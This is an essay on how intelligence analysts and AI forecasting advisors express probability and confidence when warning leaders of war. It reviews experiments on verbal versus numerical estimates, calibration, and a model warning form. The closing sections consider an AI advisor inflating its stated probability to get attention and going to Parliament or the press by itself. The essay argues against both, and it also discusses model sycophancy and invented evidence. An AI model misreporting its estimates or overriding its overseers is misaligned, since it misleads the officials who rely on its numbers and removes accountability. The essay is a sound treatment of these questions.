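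At the second town, everything depends on whether a convoy of ammunition has arrived. If it has, the analysts think an attack has a 90 percent chance, and if not, 10 percent. They have no idea which is true and treat both as equally likely, so their estimate is also 50 percent:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

A single reliable satellite image of the convoy would move this estimate to 90 or 10 percent. If the image will be available tomorrow and an attack is unlikely before then, a leader has good reason to wait before doing anything drastic. Waiting for more information about the first town would only use up time. To decide when to act, the leader most needs to know whether waiting would improve the estimate, and a briefing that gives only "50 percent" for both towns leaves that out.

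Official rules distinguish confidence from probability. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, and the UK government says the rating can also indicate how easily a judgment could change. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. These rules followed the flawed US estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, which, according to the National Intelligence University, was among those that used confidence terms without explaining them.

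Stating probability and confidence in separate sentences does not seem to be enough. For *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) ran two experiments with about 1,100 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and found that both analysts and others consistently confused the two. A statement of low confidence should make readers widen the range of probabilities they consider plausible, but confidence terms mostly moved their estimates up or down. A minister who reads that an attack is likely, but that analysts have low confidence in this judgment, may therefore conclude that an attack is less likely.

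Analysts were not always consistent about the words they use at work. Irwin and Mandel asked participants for a best estimate of what "likely" and "unlikely" meant and, after a short interval, for upper and lower limits. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave estimates and limits that were inconsistent with each other. Only 41 analysts took part, so a quarter is about ten people, but these are two of the most common terms in their profession.

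### Do numbers look more certain than they are?

The British government uses words rather than numbers because it fears that readers would think the numbers were more precise than they are, since most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data. This reason is weaker for a model's forecast, though a computed figure can also be much less reliable than it looks.

If numbers create a false sense of rigour, they should make officials too ready to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 students at two US military colleges, most of them officers at about the rank of colonel. In one scenario, the Islamic State was holding three American aid workers and special forces had a plan to rescue them. Half the participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if they were there,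 troops would "very likely" get them out alive. The others read 65 percent and 80 percent instead of these words.

At one college, where 199 officials considered only this scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Average support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. At the other college, 208 officials considered three scenarios in more and less promising versions. Numbers reduced support for this version of the raid there too, but did not significantly change support across all the scenarios. Numbers did not make officials in either group more eager to act overall.

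Friedman and colleagues do not know why numbers made people more cautious. One possible reason is that people can multiply numbers but not words such as "likely" and "very likely". Multiplying 65 percent by 80 percent shows that the raid had a 52 percent chance of saving the hostages.

The numbers also conveyed a higher risk than people usually infer from the words. One version of the scenario called harm to civilians "unlikely", and the other gave it a 35 percent chance. Friedman and colleagues cite a review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean 16 percent. The participants who read words saw all seven terms on a scale, which may have corrected their impression a little. Still, some of them probably approved the raid because they thought it was safer for civilians than the planners did.

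More caution is not always better. Waiting for more information makes sense when leaders can delay a raid until next week, but not when missiles are already in the air.

The fear of false precision has more support when officials have to produce the numbers themselves. In a second experiment, the 208 officials estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Those who answered in percentages scored about 14 percent worse on accuracy than those who chose from seven phrases. Their answers were also more extreme, on average 26 percentage points away from 50, compared with 19 for those who chose phrases. The weakest estimators accounted for most of this difference, and it was not statistically significant among the better half.

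This is a reason to train analysts, and the training may not need to be long. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A forecasting model supplies the initial number, so the problem would arise mainly when an analyst revises it.

### Whether readers want numbers

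Kent admitted that there were "reading poets" as well as writing ones, who would miss his exact meaning however carefully he chose his words. Irwin and Mandel found that most non-experts preferred numbers, while analysts were about equally split, and that most people in both groups thought numbers more informative. The reluctance to use numbers may therefore come as much from the people who write assessments as from those who read them, though many people since Kent have assumed that leaders dislike numbers.

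Friedman and colleagues cite scholars who argue that vague terms let analysts reinterpret their judgments after the event, which gives analysts a reason to prefer words to numbers. If war breaks out, they can say that "serious possibility" was a warning, and if it doesn't, they can say that they never called war probable. An inquiry can compare a hundred forecasts of 14 percent with what happened, but it can't do the same with a hundred forecasts of a "serious possibility" because the phrase doesn't specify a probability.

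A forecaster's reputation can also depend on whether the forecast is given in words or numbers. Collins and Mandel found that when a forecaster had called an event improbable and it happened anyway, people thought the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been a number. When the event did not happen, words earned more credibility. The format made no difference for forecasts of high probability. An analyst who mostly gives low probabilities of war would therefore seem slightly more credible using words in most years, but would seem more credible using numbers in a year when war broke out.

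Leaders may also prefer numbers without knowing how to use them. A former officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief that leaders' training in using probabilistic warnings is "uneven at best". That is one practitioner's opinion, but neither words, numbers nor ranges will help a minister who has never considered what probability of war would justify acting.

### The price of admitting doubt

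Officials may also worry that a leader will stop trusting an adviser who admits uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on this question with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

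| What participants read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague statement of doubt | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, while the vague statement reduced both. Across all four experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number slightly, but not trust in its source. This is reasonable, since people had just learned that the number was less exact than it looked. Calling a figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make readers see the figure as less certain. Describing a forecast as "an estimate" in a briefing therefore probably won't alert a minister to its uncertainty.

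Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw a range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it as much as other readers did.

These figures described the present, and people may judge uncertainty about the future differently. To test this, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed 2,309 people in Britain either current or projected deaths from COVID-19. For both, giving a range again had little effect on trust, but a vague statement of uncertainty could reduce trust in the numbers and their source. Their other experiment, which showed current hospital statistics to 10,519 people in 12 countries, had similar results. But they also cite an earlier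 study in which giving projected COVID-19 deaths as a range lowered trust in scientists, so the question is not fully settled.

The vague sentence in these experiments was not a verbal probability like "likely", so the results do not show that official terms reduce trust. The results also apply to some machine warnings better than others. A forecast of 10 deaths with a range from 0 to 1,000 resembles the statistics that participants read, although its range is far wider than the ranges in those statistics. A 10 to 20 percent chance of war is a range around a probability, which is harder to understand. Participants also gave their opinions immediately, whereas a minister's trust in an adviser is most tested months later, after a war that was given a 14 percent chance has broken out.

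### The readers nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested sitting heads of government with different versions of the same warning. The closest participants were the officers and civilians at the military colleges, some of whom may one day advise such a leader. They read the warnings alone, with no aides to debate them and no voters to answer to, and no lives depended on their choices. The warnings were also attributed to fictional human analysts, so the experiments cannot show whether a leader would interpret "65 percent" differently if it came from a computer.

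In 2011 President Barack Obama received numerical estimates before deciding whether to send troops to a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60 percent, while other analysts said 40. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", though other accounts have him treating it as a coin toss. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. Obama took a large risk even with these estimates, but nobody can know what he would have done if his advisers had told him only that there was a serious possibility bin Laden was there.

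## How an AI advisor should state its uncertainty

The advisers who gave Obama estimates of 40 and 60 percent could defend their numbers in person. A language model will also give a probability when asked, but the number may be only weakly related to how often the model is right.

### How a language model can express confidence

The simplest way to get an AI advisor to state its uncertainty is to ask the model for a number, such as a 14 percent chance of attack. The model can also hedge in words, though readers will probably disagree about what "likely" means, as they do with human analysts. Software can ask the model the same question 20 times and count the answers. If 17 answers identify a ship's cargo as pump parts and 3 as parts for a weapon, the split gives a rough measure of confidence. The model also calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and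 software can turn these probabilities into a score or highlight the words with low probabilities.

Forecasting bots often combine several answers into one. The standard template in one competition, for example, takes the mean or median of forecasts from several models (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, *Programming Prescience*, 2026).

When one model gives the same answer twenty times, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers rely on the same training text and often the same documents, so they can all repeat one error. A better test is to change the question, for example by asking it in another language. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI systems judged the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question. An analyst could therefore ask for a forecast in English, Russian and Ukrainian, and treat a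 wide spread as a reason to doubt all three answers.

### Scoring the numbers

A model is calibrated if attacks follow about 14 percent of its 14 percent forecasts. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, measures both calibration and how well a model separates dangerous places from safe ones. In an invented example, three models each forecast the chance of an attack in each of 100 districts, and militias then attack 14 of them.

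| Model | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% for every district | Yes | 0.241 |
| B | 60% for 20 districts, where 12 attacks follow, and 2.5% for the other 80, where 2 follow | Yes | 0.135 |
| C | 95% for the same 20 districts and 1% for the same 80 | No | 0.184 |

For model A, each district with an attack scores 0.86² + 0.86², or about 1.48, and each quiet one scores 0.14² + 0.14², or about 0.04. The average is 0.241. Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding where to send help. Model C separates the districts as well as model B does, but its forecasts are exaggerated.

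Researchers can correct a model like C by comparing its past forecasts with what happened and replacing its 95 percent with 60. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) similarly corrected language models that classified reports of conflict. Their Brier scores fell by an average of 17 percent in Nigeria and 27 percent in Cameroon. The paper calls this step mandatory because the raw probabilities were misleading and could cause many false alarms. The difference between the two countries suggests that a correction developed for one may not suit another. These models were also classifying past events, which is a different task from forecasting.

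Some scoring methods reward exaggerated forecasts. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models for probabilities about an unfolding geopolitical crisis and scored them as 1 minus the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome. The models scored between 0.63 and 0.75, but the paper attributes part of that spread to differences in response style and warns against using the scores to rank models. On the same measure, the exaggerating model C would score 0.890 and the calibrated model B 0.865. A ministry that buys a forecasting system should therefore ask which scoring method the supplier used.

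### How accurate the forecasts are

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on competition questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. They trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

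Results from the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI came third in the spring. AI systems took the top two places in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate.

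Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity between AI and human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to prediction markets will overreact to news whenever the markets do, and that language models have not matched the company's forecasters in a small sample of client work. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew an earlier judgment that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Both have a commercial interest, since Good Judgment sells human forecasts and de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. The Metaculus results are better evidence than either opinion.

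Those results mostly concern events a few months away. Typical questions in the spring were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. A good average score on such questions is encouraging, but it cannot show how well a bot would predict the first outbreak of war in a peaceful country.

A government would have to build its own record of warnings, which is hard. Dhawka and her co-authors interviewed 15 prizewinning bot builders and found that even they struggled to tell how good their bots were. Testing a model on past events is quick, but its training data may include the outcomes. A trustworthy record therefore needs forecasts that the system made before the event, and because wars are rare, it will take years to build.

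### How readers respond

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead readers if its wording conveys more confidence than its probability estimates. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). People who read a model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

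The team also wrote explanations that expressed different degrees of confidence. When they kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, they found a substantially smaller gap between how accurate readers thought the model was and how accurate it actually was. This held for all three models tested. It is good evidence for matching words to confidence, though it comes from selecting among existing results and not from a new trial.

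In 2024 Kim and colleagues tested hedges on 404 people who answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. People agreed with the AI less often, and gave more correct answers, when its response began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

People can rely too little on AI advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. A minister who overrates himself already tends to ignore good warnings, and an "I'm not sure" from the advisor would give him another reason to ignore them.

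Newer experiments suggest that where a system marks uncertainty also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Perhaps the unmarked words looked verified. Marking the relations between parts of an answer made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Marking the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers. But *PaperTrail* (2026) cites earlier work in which token-level marks reduced over-reliance, so the effect of these marks probably depends on the task and design.

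*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If a model marks ten findings as 70 percent certain and three are wrong, a reader cannot tell from the score which three are wrong.

An AI advisor's stated probability matters more for a forecast than for a claim someone can check. A minister choosing between an envoy, a troop deployment and doing nothing needs the probability that war will break out next month, because nobody can look up the answer. Someone can check whether a ship is carrying weapons parts, so the analyst needs the evidence more than the probability.

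### Faults particular to these advisors

Language models tend to agree with the person asking, partly because their training rewards answers that people like. An analyst who asks "Could these be parts for a nuclear weapon?" may get support for a suspicion that a neutral question would not have raised. Nobody has published the question behind the false report about the Chinese ship, so it is unclear whether its wording contributed. An analyst can check for this effect by asking in one session how likely the cargo is to be for weapons and in another how likely it is to be for anything else. If the answers are 60 and 70 percent, they add up to more than 100, so the wording must be affecting at least one of them.

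A model can also invent evidence, such as a document that does not exist or a claim that a real document does not contain. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research in which people noticed whether a model's answers were consistent more than whether they were correct. Even a careful reader may therefore believe a false but consistent account. Sources that the reader can open protect better against this. In research that *PaperTrail* summarises, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

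An AI advisor would do better to put a specific doubt beside the claim it affects than to attach the same disclaimer to every answer. A note that "AI can make mistakes" is true of every answer, so it cannot help an analyst decide which ones to check. *PaperTrail* cites an experiment in which a simple, persistent disclaimer was effective, but participants in an experiment see a disclaimer for a short time, while an analyst may see it every day for years. Doctors' experience with drug alerts suggests that the analyst will stop reading it.

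Good formatting can make a guess look like a vetted report. In the ship case, Schuler, citing CNN, says the analyst had AI rewrite the finding as a standard report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence product. Rewriting an answer this way can also remove any doubts it originally expressed. One remedy is a form with a separate field for each kind of evidence, which the software must leave visibly blank if there is none.

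### A model warning

The table below rewrites the ship finding on such a form. The original report is not public, so the details in italics are invented.

| Line | The ship finding, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Origin | A chatbot produced this finding after an analyst asked about the ship's manifest. *No specialist has reviewed it.* |
| Event, place and period | A Chinese ship in the Middle East is carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *The claim covers its current voyage, which ends in 36 hours.* |
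| Probability and base rate | *About 9 percent. About 1 in 500 ships on this route carries such components.* |
| Strength of evidence | *Weak. One expert opinion could move the estimate below 1 percent or above 60 percent.* |
| Sourced or inferred | *Sourced: page 3 of the manifest lists 40 high-strength steel tubes (link to the page). Inferred: the tubes are for a weapons programme. No document states this.* |
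| Record on similar warnings | *None. Nobody has scored this chatbot on cargo manifests.* |
| What would change the estimate | *An engineer's reading of the tube specifications, or a copy of the buyer's order.* |
| Cost of waiting | *Low for 24 hours. Aircraft can follow the ship, and forces can still board it before it reaches port.* |

An AI advisor should state the period its warning covers, so that a reviewer can score the warning later. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), which is about climate tipping points, argues that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no timescale. The same is true of a warning that an assault is "imminent", because the word doesn't say by when the assault should happen.

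The base rate shows how much of the estimate comes from the new evidence. In the example, the manifest entry is 50 times as common on ships that carry weapons components as on other ships. The odds therefore rise from 1:499 to 50:499, a probability of about 9 percent. A reader who saw only the suspicious tubes would probably guess much higher.

The form should keep the exact probability, because rounding can erase a warning. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which tests a way to combine human and AI judgments, converted every geopolitical forecast below 50 percent into a prediction that the event would not happen. That may work for comparing yes-or-no answers, but it would turn both the 9 percent forecast about the ship and a 14 percent forecast of mass killing into "no".

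The line on strength of evidence describes how far the estimate could move, rather than giving a rating such as "low confidence", because people tend to mistake such ratings for a lower probability. The line on what would change the estimate also gives the staff something to work on while they wait.

The instructions Metaculus gives its own bots contain some of the same elements. Before giving a probability, each bot must write down the time left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. It must also give extra weight to the status quo. None of these bots reached the top ten in spring 2026, so following the instructions is not enough to produce the best forecasts, but it makes the reasoning easier to inspect. It would be useful to add to the form a scenario in which the warning is false. For the ship, the scenario might be that an oil company ordered the tubes.

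At 9 percent, boarding would make sense only if it averted at least 11 times the harm it risked, and waiting a day would do little harm. An officer who read this version would probably call an engineer before sending aircraft. But the form can't guarantee that, because a chatbot that misidentified the cargo could also have reported a 90 percent probability and strong evidence. The link to the manifest and the note that nobody has reviewed the finding provide most of the protection, but only if the software fills them in from its own records instead of using the chatbot's output.

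Experiments support some parts of this form. Numbers helped students decide when to salt roads, verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and matching words to confidence improved readers' estimates of accuracy. However, none of the participants were ministers reading about a possible war. The lines on origin, past record and the consequences of waiting are based on judgment, and so is the choice of eight lines rather than fewer. A ministry could test the form by giving half its desk officers the old format and half the new one, with some deliberately false findings in both.

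It could also test an explanation of why the model is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from the usual explanation of the model's verdict. For the ship, the usual explanation would be that weapons programmes use steel tubes, while the explanation of the uncertainty would be that oil companies use them too. The second seems more likely to make an officer pause.

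### Whether the advisor should recommend action

An advisor that recommends sending an envoy has in effect decided how likely conflict must be before the government acts. The minister should make that decision, because the minister answers to Parliament for it. A recommendation can also shield officials from blame, as it may have done for judges who granted lenient bail.

On the other hand, a bare probability leaves a busy minister to work out how to act on it. Students in the road-salting experiments decided best when they saw both the probability and the advice. Warnings of mass violence often fail because nobody has linked them to a workable response. Readers can also take "very unlikely" as advice to do nothing, so leaving out the advice does not make a warning neutral. And people who are given advice do not simply obey it, as the judge in Dane County showed.

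It is better for the advisor to apply thresholds that the minister has already approved. It could report that a 14 percent chance of war is above the ministry's 5 percent threshold for sending an envoy but below its 20 percent threshold for deploying troops. The recommendation would then follow from the minister's own policy, and Parliament could question the minister about it. If no threshold exists, the advisor can give the break-even point. At 14 percent, an action is worth taking if the war losses it would avert are at least about seven times its cost.

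The rule for attacks should be stricter. Before a boarding or an air strike, the advisor should list the checks that nobody has done yet and not recommend proceeding. A missile alarm should still be an instruction to take shelter, since troops have no time to consider a probability. Apart from the salting experiments, the case for this division rests on judgment.

### Whether it should press harder when ignored

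Governments failed to act on warnings about El Fasher for more than two years, and an officer held back Siman-Tov's report in 1973. A machine can repeat a warning without risking its career or getting tired. If a warning concerns thousands of lives and the minister has not responded, it seems wrong for the system to stop after one message.

A minister's failure to respond to warnings does not make war more likely. If the chance was 14 percent yesterday and nothing else has changed, it is still 14 percent today. An advisor that raised the figure to 30 percent to get attention would worsen its expected Brier score from 0.241 to 0.292. Officials who noticed the habit would start to discount all its numbers, including those it had not inflated. Using more emphatic language instead would do similar damage and give nobody a number to check.

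Repeated reminders about 200 countries could soon overload a ministry, as drug alerts overload doctors. The minister may also have a good reason to do nothing, such as secret talks that are missing from the system's data.

The advisor should therefore repeat a warning only if something relevant has changed. New evidence might push the estimate across another threshold, or an option might be about to expire. In July 2023, for example, peacekeepers had about four months to reach El Fasher before the roads became passable for RSF trucks. A system could reasonably have sent a reminder with one month left, even if its estimate had not changed, because waiting had become riskier.

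If nobody acknowledges a warning within a day, it should go to a second named official under a rule the ministry wrote beforehand. This would cover a message that goes unread or an officer who fails to pass it on. Once a minister has read the warning and recorded a reason for rejecting it, the advisor should not raise it again until it has something new to report.

That restraint is risky, because a minister could record a poor reason and let a massacre happen. In that case, people rather than the machine should press the matter. An analyst can dissent, an inspector can read the file, and a committee can call the minister to explain. If the machine went to Parliament or the press by itself, it would be deciding what to keep secret and whom to overrule, and no forum could hold it to account for that choice.
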